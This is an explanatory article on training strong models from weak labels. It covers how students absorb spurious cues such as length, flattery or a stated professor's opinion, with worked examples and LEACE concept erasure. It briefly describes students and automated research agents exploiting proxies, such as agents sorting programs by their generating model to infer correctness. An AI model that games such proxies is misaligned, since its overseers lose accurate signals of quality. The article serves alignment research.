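# Suppressing Known Spurious Features Before Training a Strong Model on Weak Labels

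## Weak labels, distractors and the idea of suppressing them

Developers usually train a machine-learning model on examples paired with answers, called labels, that come from people or another model. Labels are weak when their source is less capable than the model being trained. Some weak labels are wrong, often systematically, because the labeller relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. A strong model trained on these labels may learn the cue instead of the concept. For instance, if the people who rate a chatbot's answers tend to favour long ones, a model trained on their ratings may learn to measure length rather than quality.

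One response is to identify such cues beforehand and make them harder for the model to use. An engineer can delete a cue from the model's internal activations, retrain the final layer on examples where the cue is uninformative, or rebalance the training data so that the cue no longer correlates with the labels. Researchers developed most of these techniques for correctly labeled data, mostly images. There is much less evidence on the newer question of whether they still work when the labels are weak.

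### Training on weak labels

The standard experiment comes from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) used existing models to study a future problem, in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small pretrained model, the supervisor, stood in for the people. The researchers first fine-tuned it (trained it further on a specific task) on true labels, and its predictions on a fresh set of examples became the weak labels. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels to find the ceiling, which is the accuracy the student could have reached with perfect supervision.

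A student that copied its supervisor exactly, errors included, would be no more accurate than the supervisor. Students usually did better, and this is what the term weak-to-strong generalization refers to. Burns and colleagues measured it as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

If the supervisor is right on 70% of test examples, the student on 80% and the ceiling model on 90%, the student has recovered 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means training on weak labels worked as well as training on true ones.

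The original results, first released in 2023, covered models of the GPT-4 family across seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language classification datasets. PGR on chess puzzles was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were worst for reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, and students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the errors. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, later repeated the language experiments, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It found positive PGR on all 21 datasets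 that left room for improvement.

Plain training on weak labels has not become much better since, though more elaborate methods have. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods for five days and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best of these methods scored 0.94 when applied to mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Nobody has yet shown that such gains carry over to a production model. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training gave half a point of improvement, which is within the noise. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when supervisor and student are closer in size. On some tasks,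 weak training fails outright. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, found that GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' answers to school-level problems.

### Distractors, groups and salience

In a collection of photographs of cows and camels, most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) also uses this example. The labels are meant to identify the animal, so the animal is the intended concept. The ground is a distractor because it correlates with the label but isn't what the label is about. A distractor is also called a spurious feature or a shortcut, although the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses "shortcut" only for cases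 where a model actually bases its decisions on the spurious correlation.

Someone has to decide which feature is the distractor, because the photographs alone don't determine it. If the task were to classify habitats, the ground would be the intended concept and the animal would be the distractor. Collecting more photographs won't settle the question, since cows really do live on grass.

A group is the set of examples that share one combination of intended concept and distractor. Suppose 1,000 photographs fall into four groups: 475 cows on grass, 475 camels on sand, 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. The last two are the minority groups, where the usual correlation between animal and ground doesn't hold. A model that classifies by the ground alone gets 95% of the photographs right but every minority photograph wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where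 it does worst, is zero.

PGR can completely hide a model's reliance on a distractor. If the supervisor's accuracy is 85% and the ceiling is 97%, the model that uses only the ground has a PGR of 0.83, which looks like a success. An experiment on distractors therefore has to report worst-group accuracy or test on data where the correlation is absent.

Weak labels make these groups harder to identify. Groups depend on the true animal, but in practice only the weak supervisor's label is available. A supervisor that relies on the ground will label a cow on sand "camel". Sorting the photographs by label and ground then puts that cow with the ordinary camels on sand, which hides the minority examples where they would be most useful.

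Salience is how readily a model uses a feature when several features fit the labels. Burns and colleagues measured the salience of a task in two ways: how easily one can prompt the model to do it, and how well a linear classifier can read the answer from the model's activations. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a formula, worked out for a simplified linear model. For logistic regression with unlimited data, a feature that agrees with the label on a share ρ of the training examples has salience

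s = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

When the data has no noise, training ends at the separating line with the widest margin, and a feature's salience is instead the square of its magnitude. In both cases, the classifier gets an example right when the features pointing to the right answer have more total salience than those pointing to the wrong one.

Alavi assumes true labels, but the formula can also be applied to weak ones. Suppose the labels agree with the ground on 95% of photographs and with the animal on 90%. The saliences are then 2.9 for the ground and 2.2 for the animal, and the model calls a cow on sand a camel. If the labels instead agree with the animal on 97% of photographs, its salience rises to 3.5 and the model gets the cow right. A supervisor that relies on the ground does the opposite, lowering the labels' agreement with the animal and raising their agreement with the ground.

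How much a model relies on a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature from the input, as well as on how well the feature agrees with the labels. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease availability and varied it separately from predictivity, using synthetic data with true labels. They gave each example a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut feature, and then amplified the shortcut. With enough amplification, networks preferred the shortcut even though it predicted the label less reliably. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. In an image version, the features were the colours of a circle and a square, and an image classifier favoured the colour of whichever shape covered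 more pixels. This may be why backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph, so often distract models from the object in front.

Pretraining determines much of which features are available to a model before it sees any labels. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a 2021 finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how extractable it was after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it. But a model can represent a feature without preferring it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested this on the language model RoBERTa, using sentences whose labels fitted two rules equally well, one grammatical and one superficial, such as whether "the" comes before "a". RoBERTa did come to prefer the grammatical rule, but only "eventually", in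 the words of the paper's title. Ordinary training does little to correct a bad preference because, as the survey of shortcuts points out, examples and labels never specify how the model should solve the task.

### The hypothesis

Burns and colleagues explain weak-to-strong generalization by the knowledge the student already has. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor's labels only need to elicit that knowledge. Suppression extends this idea. If the student represents the intended concept but fails to use it because a distractor fits the weak labels at least as well, then weakening the distractor should let even poor labels elicit the concept.

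EleutherAI explains the idea in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's flawed rule than for the true one, since the flawed rule produced them. The student can still learn the true rule if its prior, meaning its preference from pretraining, favours that rule strongly enough. Suppressing a distractor amounts to lowering the prior on one wrong rule.

Experiments with weak labels give decent support to the premise that the student already represents the concept. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a linear classifier on the untuned student's activations, and it reached 72% accuracy. Fine-tuning the student on weak labels made the right answer easier to read from its activations, and the same kind of classifier then reached 78%. A student fine-tuned on true labels throughout reached 82%.

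Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, followed the effect through pretraining, using 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Students built on roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones succeeded, and their performance correlated with how accurately a linear classifier could read the concept beforehand (R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on a harmlessness dataset). Some of that correlation comes from the design, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of a frozen model and could hardly have used anything a linear classifier cannot read.

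There is also a small theorem that makes the hypothesis precise. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that fit a linear function to their own representation. In the simplest case the student's squared error is

A + ‖Pe‖²

where e is the supervisor's error, Pe is the part of that error the student's representation can express, and A is the error the student would have with true labels. The student inherits Pe in full and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average error produce a student error of 3 or of 6, depending only on whether the large error falls inside what the student can express. The paper is about choosing supervisors, but the formula applies to distractors too. Removing a distractor from the representation can only shrink Pe, and it shrinks it most when the supervisor's mistakes follow that distractor. It can also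 only raise A, because a smaller representation may lose part of the intended concept. Whether suppression pays depends on which change is larger.

Some of the evidence is less encouraging. Burns and colleagues suspect that their reward modelling results were poor because pretrained models do not represent people's preferences saliently. When they first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without the ratings, PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. This made the intended concept more salient rather than weakening its rivals. If the student lacks the concept altogether, suppressing the rivals leaves it with nothing better to use. EleutherAI tried several ways of relying more on the student's own representation, such as dropping the examples where a classifier on its activations disagreed most with the weak labels, but none helped consistently. Its researchers concluded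 that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about those tasks. The PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences suggests there is more room for improvement elsewhere. None of these experiments suppressed a distractor, so they bear on the premise behind suppression without testing whether it works.

### Where to intervene, and what one has to know

Training on weak labels offers three places to act against a distractor. In each of them one has to be able to name it. Beyond that the demands differ:

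| Place | What changes | Where one needs the distractor's value | Where one needs true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which examples the student sees, or how much each counts | On every training example | Nowhere in principle, but weak labels misplace examples among the groups |
| Representation | The activations, so that a classifier can no longer read the distractor from them | On enough examples to compute the edit | Nowhere |
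| Last layer | The weights that turn features into a prediction | On a small retraining set | On the same small set |

Some distractors are much easier to measure than others. A program can count the words in an answer, but identifying the ground in a photograph takes an annotator or an image model. Whether an answer flatters the user is a matter of judgment, and a weak supervisor may get that wrong as well.

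The oldest approach is to work on the data. Liu and colleagues list giving minority groups more weight, sampling fewer majority examples, and training to reduce the loss of the worst group. Wen and colleagues used a simple form of balancing in their coding test, making correct and incorrect programs equally common at every level of difficulty so that a model could not guess correctness from difficulty alone. Their AI agents still found a cue by working out how to sort the programs by which language model had written them, since some of those models were right more often than others.

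Concept erasure, which edits the representation, requires the least knowledge of the intended concept. Methods such as LEACE compute the edit from examples marked with the distractor's value, and the student then trains on the weak labels as before. Erasure is therefore the most natural fit when true labels are unavailable.

Retraining the last layer assumes, much as the hypothesis does, that the network has already learned the intended concept but gives it too little weight. The best-known version is deep feature reweighting, by Kirichenko and colleagues. It needs group annotations, as Alavi notes, and so requires true labels for at least a small sample. Anyone with such a sample could also fine-tune the student on it directly, so a fair test of last-layer retraining has to include that comparison.

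## How a student trained on weak labels picks up a distractor

A student can learn to rely on a distractor even when most of its labels are correct, and it can then perform worse than the supervisor that labelled its data. Both effects appear in an example with only two features.

### A two-feature example

Suppose each input has an intended concept C and a distractor D. Each takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, and they agree on 80% of inputs, so their correlation is 0.6. The supervisor copies its label from C with probability 0.4 and from D with probability 0.6. For example, a rater might read 40% of answers carefully and judge the rest by their length.

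These labels are 88% accurate. They are always right on the 80% of inputs where C and D agree, and they are right 40% of the time on the other 20%, the minority groups, which adds 8 points. They match D on 92% of inputs, which are the 80% where C and D agree plus the 12% where the label is wrong.

The student now fits a weighted sum aC + bD to the labels by least squares, meaning that it picks the weights with the smallest average squared difference from the labels. The labels have a correlation of 0.76 with C and 0.84 with D, so the best weights satisfy

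a + 0.6b = 0.76

0.6a + b = 0.84

The solution is a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the same proportions in which the supervisor used the two features. The student answers with the sign of the sum, and D outweighs C wherever they differ, so the student answers D on every input. It scores 80%, 8 points below its supervisor, and its worst-group accuracy is zero. Training on true labels would have given a = 1, b = 0 and a perfect score, so the PGR is (0.80 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or −0.67. Logistic regression, which is more commonly used for classification, also gives D the larger weight.

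The student loses those 8 points because it cannot tell when the supervisor was using C. On minority inputs the label follows D three times in five, so the student matches the most labels by answering D every time. A student trained by a supervisor that favours the distractor therefore learns to use only the distractor.

A slightly better supervisor would have produced a perfect student. If the label equals C with probability p on the 20% of examples where C and the distractor disagree, the supervisor's accuracy is 80% + 20% × p, and the student follows C when p exceeds one half. A supervisor with 89% accuracy therefore produces a student with 80% accuracy, and one with 91% produces a student with 100%. Real students are unlikely to change this abruptly, because they have many more features and limited data. Still, when two features fit the labels almost equally well, a small difference between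 supervisors can greatly change the student's accuracy.

As with the cows and camels, you can't tell from the data alone which feature is the distractor. If D were the intended concept, the same labels would be 92% accurate and the student would be 100% accurate. Li and Cai prove a more general version of this for students that learn linearly. They construct two worlds with identical inputs and weak labels. A student trained on one supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. Without true labels, any procedure for predicting which will happen is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds.

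### Predictable errors and random errors

Suppose the supervisor had used C alone but mislabelled a random 12% of inputs, so that its accuracy was again 88%. Least squares would then give C a weight of 0.76 and D a weight of zero, and the student would be right every time.

The difference comes from where the errors fall. A student that minimises its average loss predicts roughly the average label for each kind of input it can tell apart. If a share ε of the labels for one kind are wrong, their average is

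(1 − 2ε) × C

This has the right sign as long as ε is below one half. Random errors are equally common in every group, so they pull each average towards zero without changing its sign. Errors that follow a distractor are concentrated in the minority groups, where they can outnumber the correct labels even if they are rare overall.

| | Labels that mix C and D | Labels with random errors |
|---|---|---|
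| Label accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Error rate where C and D agree | 0% | 12% |
| Error rate where C and D differ | 60% | 12% |
| Student's weight on C | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Student's weight on D | 0.6 | 0 |
| Student accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| Student's worst-group accuracy | 0% | 100% |

More data helps with random errors but makes predictable ones worse. At an error rate of 12%, wrong labels outnumber right ones in less than one in a thousand samples of 11 inputs of the same kind. At the minority groups' error rate of 60%, they do so in about 75% of samples of 11 inputs and about 98% of samples of 101.

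Li and Cai's formula shows the same result in terms of squared error. The labels have a mean squared error of 0.48 in both cases. When the labels mix C and D, the student can express 0.288 of this error, because that part is a function of the two features. With random errors it can express only 0.058, which shrinks the weight on C without changing any answer. The student filters out the rest, which depends on coin tosses that its representation doesn't contain.

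*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about pretrained models. The strong model learns those of the weak model's mistakes that it can express through its own principal representations, roughly the dominant directions in its activations. Other theories rely on the student having some advantage over its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, heavier or different regularization (a penalty that discourages complicated solutions), and early stopping. Regularization and early stopping keep the student from learning errors that are hard to fit, but they offer little protection against a simple, prominent distractor because the student fits it early.

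### Changing the errors while keeping the accuracy

Burns and colleagues tested these ideas on weak labels in an appendix. In their first test, the supervisors were linear classifiers trained on the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features of a mid-sized GPT-4-family model's activations on SciQ, a set of science questions. The student was a linear classifier with access to all the features, so it could match any supervisor exactly by ignoring the features that supervisor lacked.

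The students were barely more accurate than these supervisors, and they agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right. Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisors' labels with true labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels became far more accurate than the labels themselves.

In a third version, Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping up to a tenth of the 300-feature supervisor's labels. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor was before the flips. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the predictable ones, as the two-feature example suggests. But the supervisors were linear classifiers on one dataset, and they were built to be easy to imitate.

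They then fine-tuned whole language models on sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. For each set, they started from true labels and flipped as many as a real weak model would have got wrong. They flipped the labels of the longest prompts in one set, the shortest in another, and a random selection in a third. In a fourth, they flipped the labels of the examples where a model trained on true labels was least confident, and in a fifth, those where it was most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between the label sets on all three datasets for which they plotted it.

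The student also learned different kinds of errors at different speeds. With labels from a real weak model, it often improved for a while and then began to learn the weak model's errors. It learned errors much faster when they fell on the longest prompts. With random errors, it often kept improving until the end of training. Burns and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the good results, because it is easy to invent errors that a student will ignore, and human errors may be very different.

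In the prompt-length sets, length predicts only whether a label is wrong, whereas D in the two-feature example predicts which label an input gets. A student therefore has to combine length with the right answer to reproduce the errors. Fine-tuned language models evidently can do this, at least when the long prompts are the mislabelled ones. A rater who gives up on long texts might produce errors of this kind, but a rater who prefers long texts would make length a distractor like D.

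In their most extreme test, they made the weak labels trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to every prompt in which the speaker says they think the answer is correct, or incorrect, and asks for the model's opinion. The stated view was always the weak label, so the supervisor's judgement became a distractor that matched the labels perfectly. They compared plain fine-tuning with training that included a confidence loss, an extra term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels.

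| Average PGR across tasks | Original prompts | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

Almost all of the weak-to-strong generalization disappeared. The students were the same pretrained models and presumably knew as much about the tasks as before, so the drop shows how much generalization depends on which other features fit the labels. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average of 0.046 ± 0.108 is hard to distinguish from zero. The test is harsher than most real cases, since a distractor such as length never matches the labels on every example.

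### Features more salient than the truth

The two-feature student starts with no preference between C and D, but a pretrained model may already favour one of them. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a feature is more salient to the model than the truth. They tested two families of methods. Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw accurate answers from a pretrained model without labels for the task. Easy-to-hard generalization trains a model on true labels for an easy task, with the aim of improving its answers on a hard one. Because the study did not test fine-tuning on weak labels or any other weak-to-strong method, it provides evidence about which features a model prefers by default, but only indirect evidence about what a weakly supervised student learns.

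*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) had already raised this concern about contrast-consistent search (CCS), an unsupervised method that looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a claim and its denial get opposite, confident scores. This direction is meant to represent truth. The paper proved that arbitrary features satisfy the same condition, and its experiments suggested that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

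Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. One experiment used GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B saw one correct and one incorrect solution and had to judge which was better. The researchers then attached a distractor to one of the two solutions, chosen at random, so that it carried no information about which was correct:

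| Added feature | What changed | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt reported that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions | A drop of more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | One solution gained extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution was in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

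The figures apply to most methods, but not all. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features, but they didn't measure salience separately, so the explanation partly restates the result. A professor's opinion is also reasonable evidence about a sum in ordinary life, which could be why a pretrained model is influenced by it.

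Two more experiments used text in which the competing features occur naturally. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. Almost every method's predictions still did so when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct.

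Results were similar on Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. The question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the predictions from every method except one tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples. A clearly worded question was therefore not enough to make most of these methods use the intended concept.

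The researchers also tried to repair the methods, for example by combining many predictors in an ensemble in case some of them had found the right concept. They used 128 or 256 probes (linear classifiers on the model's activations), which either pointed in random directions or followed the principal components, the main directions of variation in the activations. They weighted each probe by whether it agreed with the rest or by how well it did on the easy task.

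Another idea was to add correct labels for an easy task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. These labels were used to train a probe directly, to choose the weights in an ensemble, or to add a term to the CCS objective. The easy task doesn't involve politics or professors, so a feature that predicts its labels should have more to do with truth.

Neither idea worked reliably. The ensembles of principal components were the only methods that avoided political leaning on LIAR, but they failed to avoid the competing feature on Civil Comments. The probe trained on easy data alone still followed political leaning on LIAR. A published technique for normalising activations, designed to reduce the influence of salient distractors, made no appreciable difference to the sycophancy result. In a later summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan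 and colleagues also blamed features such as answer length for poor results in distinguishing safe computer commands from malicious ones.

Weak labels could make this problem better or worse. The professor in the GSM8K experiment is right half the time, so if a supervisor ignored the professor, its labels would be uncorrelated with the professor's opinion, and a least-squares student would give that opinion no weight. If the supervisor tended to trust the professor, its labels would reinforce the student's existing preference. Canavan and colleagues also point out that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to the unsupervised objectives they tested. These losses strengthen the student's confident predictions, so they could also strengthen a distractor if those predictions are based on it.

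Labels are also the only way to teach a model some concepts. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method that searches for consistent labels that the model can easily predict from one another. On GSM8K, the method matched training on true labels. But when they defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, it did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favored mentioning the sun.

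### Larger students copy fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their weak supervisor less often than smaller ones did, especially on examples the supervisor had got wrong. This happened even though the students were trained to imitate the supervisor, and even without early stopping. It suggests that strong students don't simply learn every error they can express, since larger students would then copy their supervisors more closely. One possible reason is that a small model's mistakes depend on quirks that a larger model doesn't share, so they are effectively noise to the larger model.

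The confidence loss reduced the copying further, mainly because students repeated fewer of the weak labels' mistakes. In a few cases, the student's predictions matched the true labels more often than the weak labels it was trained on.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) give more detailed figures for openly available models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 language tasks, using the confidence loss. Supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, weakly trained students 82.5% and students trained on true labels 86.3%, for a PGR of about 0.46. Goel and colleagues then looked at the test examples that the supervisor got wrong and the student trained on true labels got right. The weakly trained students got 71.9% of these right, so they did not repeat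 most of the supervisor's errors on them.

Early training may explain part of this, because a student can follow the intended concept at first if that concept is modestly more salient than the distractor. In the two-feature example, suppose the student represents C with a magnitude 10% larger than D's and learns by gradient descent from zero weights. C's influence on the prediction initially grows in proportion to 0.76 × 1.1², or 0.92, compared with 0.84 for D, so the student first follows C and scores 100%. If training continues until the fit is complete, the influences settle at 0.4 for C and 0.6 for D, as before, and accuracy falls to 80%.

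Burns and colleagues saw this rise and fall in practice. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often peaked and then dropped before one full pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak required true labels. When they chose the stopping point by agreement with held-out weak labels, they got only about a third of the benefit on the language tasks.

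Whether the student learns the distractor instead of the intended concept depends on how well the distractor fits the labels, how salient the intended concept is and how long training lasts. The make-up of the data also matters. Liu and colleagues found that the student's gain tends to shrink as the share of minority examples in its data moves away from the share in its supervisor's data.

Distractors are still unsafe to ignore, because the errors in these experiments came mostly from small models, and Burns and colleagues caution that human errors may be easier to imitate. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so future ones will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. A rater's preference for long or flattering answers is also a much simpler pattern than the scattered errors of a small network.

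Goel and colleagues give another reason for caution. They measured how alike two models are by comparing how often their answers agree with the agreement one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by how much they agree beyond what their accuracy predicts. Two independent models that each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them, so only agreement above 82% counts as similarity. The more similar a supervisor and student were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Part of this reflects the accuracy gap between the two models, and controlling for that gap weakens the correlation to −0.35. A distractor that both models favour would produce this kind of overlap, although the study did not look for the causes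 of shared mistakes. It also found, across 130 language models, that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, a student will have fewer chances to correct its supervisor.

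## Erasing a known concept from the representation with LEACE

The student in the two-feature example answers D on every input because D fits the weak labels better than C does. Without D in its representation, the student would have to learn from whatever remained. The standard tool for removing a feature like D is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a formula derived by Belrose and colleagues (2023). It stops every linear classifier from predicting a chosen concept while changing the representation as little as possible.

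LEACE needs the student's representation of each example, X, and the value of the concept to erase, Z, such as "grass" or "sand". It doesn't use the task labels, so a weak supervisor's mistakes can't corrupt the edit. An engineer can fit the formula once on examples where Z is known, then apply it to examples where Z is unknown.

### Hiding a concept from linear classifiers

The goal is linear guardedness, in which no linear classifier predicts Z from X better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

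- X linearly guards Z.
- The average of X is the same for every value of Z.
- Every component of X has zero covariance with Z.

The first two conditions are equivalent because a linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average representation. For the usual convex losses, such as squared error and cross-entropy, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average output. If all the classes have the same average representation, the classifier's average output is the same for each class, and always guessing that output does at least as well. If the averages differ, a classifier can beat the constant guess by putting a small weight on the direction of the difference.

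The third condition follows from a short identity. For component i of X and class j,

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) × (average of Xᵢ in class j − overall average of Xᵢ)

The covariances are therefore all zero exactly when the class averages are equal. Since the conditions concern only averages, a nonlinear classifier may still predict Z.

### The smallest edit that works

LEACE looks for an edit of the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a vector. The covariance of the edited representation with Z is PΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ is the original covariance between X and Z. The edit therefore hides Z exactly when P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. Setting P to zero would do this, but it would also destroy everything else. LEACE instead picks the edit with the smallest mean squared distance between x and r(x), which is

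r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, W is the whitening matrix (the inverse square root of the covariance of X), Q projects onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The computation has three steps:

1. Subtract the average and whiten, so that the components are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.
2. Take the part of the result that lies along the directions that covary with Z. A concept with k values has at most k − 1 such directions.
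3. Reverse the whitening on that part and subtract it from the original representation.

Whitening makes the edit minimal. Each original component is a weighted sum of whitened components. Because the whitened components are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the mean squared change to an original component is the sum of the squared changes to its weights. The weights on directions that covary with Z must become zero, and the rest can stay the same. The same edit is the smallest under any weighting of the directions, so nobody has to decide which parts of the representation matter most.

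For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ × w·(x − μ)

where δ is the difference between the two class averages and w points the same way as the best linear predictor of Z, scaled so that w·δ = 1. LEACE thus uses the best linear predictor to measure how strongly an example shows the concept, and then moves the example along the difference of averages by that amount.

### Erasing D in the two-feature example

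The student's representation is the pair (C, D), and Z is D. The best linear predictor of D is D itself. C averages 0.6 when D is +1 and −0.6 when D is −1, so LEACE subtracts 0.6D from the first component and D from the second. What remains is

(C − 0.6D, 0)

The first component always has the same sign as C, and its size is 0.4 where C and D agree and 1.6 where they differ. Its average is zero for either value of D. For example, when D is +1, the component is 0.4 on 80% of inputs and −1.6 on the other 20%, so the weighted values cancel.

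Suppose the supervisor copies its label from C with probability q and from D otherwise. The labels copied from D have no covariance with C − 0.6D, so the total covariance comes entirely from the labels copied from C:

q × (1 − 0.36) = 0.64q

This is positive for any q above zero, so the student learns to follow C. With q at 0.4, as before, least squares gives C − 0.6D a weight of 0.4. The student's output changes from 0.4C + 0.6D to 0.4C − 0.24D, which always has the sign of C. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 100%, its worst-group accuracy from 0% to 100%, and its PGR from −0.67 to 1.

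The result for small q assumes plenty of data. If q were 0.05 and the student had only 100 examples, the weight would have the wrong sign by chance about a third of the time, and the student would then get every answer wrong.

Erasure makes every answer right but doubles the total squared error, from 0.288 to 0.590. In Li and Cai's formula, it cuts the inherited part of the supervisor's error from 0.288 to 0.230 but raises A, the error the student would have with true labels, from zero to 0.36, because C − 0.6D is a distorted copy of C. Only the sign of the output counts for a classifier, but the distortion would affect a reward model whose scores are used in further training.

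### The cost to the majority

Real representations are noisy, and noise makes the distortion matter for accuracy as well. Suppose the student sees C plus Gaussian noise instead of C itself. Erasing D still subtracts 0.6D, so where C and D agree the signal shrinks from 1 to 0.4 and the noise stays the same size. With the supervisor's q at 0.4, the results are:

| Standard deviation of noise | Accuracy without erasure | With erasure, C and D agree | With erasure, C and D differ | With erasure, overall |
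|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 95% | 100% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 79% | 100% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 66% | 95% | 71% |

The majority group now has the lowest accuracy. At a noise level of 0.5, the student still scores below its supervisor's 88%, although the noisy reading of C alone would be right 98% of the time. Above a noise level of about 0.6, erasing D gives lower overall accuracy than leaving it in place.

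He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, describe the same effect in image models, using true labels. They study erasure as a privacy measure for hospitals that share image representations. For example, the task might be to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient has a chest tube. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so the two often occur together. After LEACE, the positive and negative cases that overlap come from the two majority groups, here collapsed lungs with a tube and healthy lungs without one. The paper gives a formula that predicts the loss of task performance from statistics measured before erasure. Its predictions tracked the actual losses across 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs.

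They also prove that no linear edit can avoid the problem entirely. If the task and the attribute are associated, a representation that hides the attribute both overall and within each task class can't carry a linear signal for the task. For instance, in the two-feature example, among inputs where C is +1, the edited component is 0.4 when D is +1 and 1.6 when D is −1, so a linear classifier restricted to those inputs can still predict D perfectly.

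### Choosing the data for the fit

LEACE subtracts 0.6D because C and D have a correlation of 0.6 in the data used to fit it. With a correlation of r, the edit leaves C − rD. It removes only D when r = 0, but removes C as well when r = 1, because C and D are then indistinguishable in the data.

An engineer can often create data with r = 0 without task labels, by showing the same animal on two backgrounds or padding the same answer to two lengths. In the two-feature example, if LEACE is fitted on such data, the trained student is right 98% of the time in every group at a noise level of 0.5. The student could even learn from a supervisor that used only D, since those labels would still match C on 80% of inputs. If LEACE is fitted on the original data instead, the student learns nothing from that supervisor. However, after fitting on the r = 0 data, a linear classifier can still guess D from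 C with 80% accuracy, so the training data no longer meet the definition of linear guardedness. This does no harm when the aim is to make the student use C, though it would be a serious flaw in a privacy tool.

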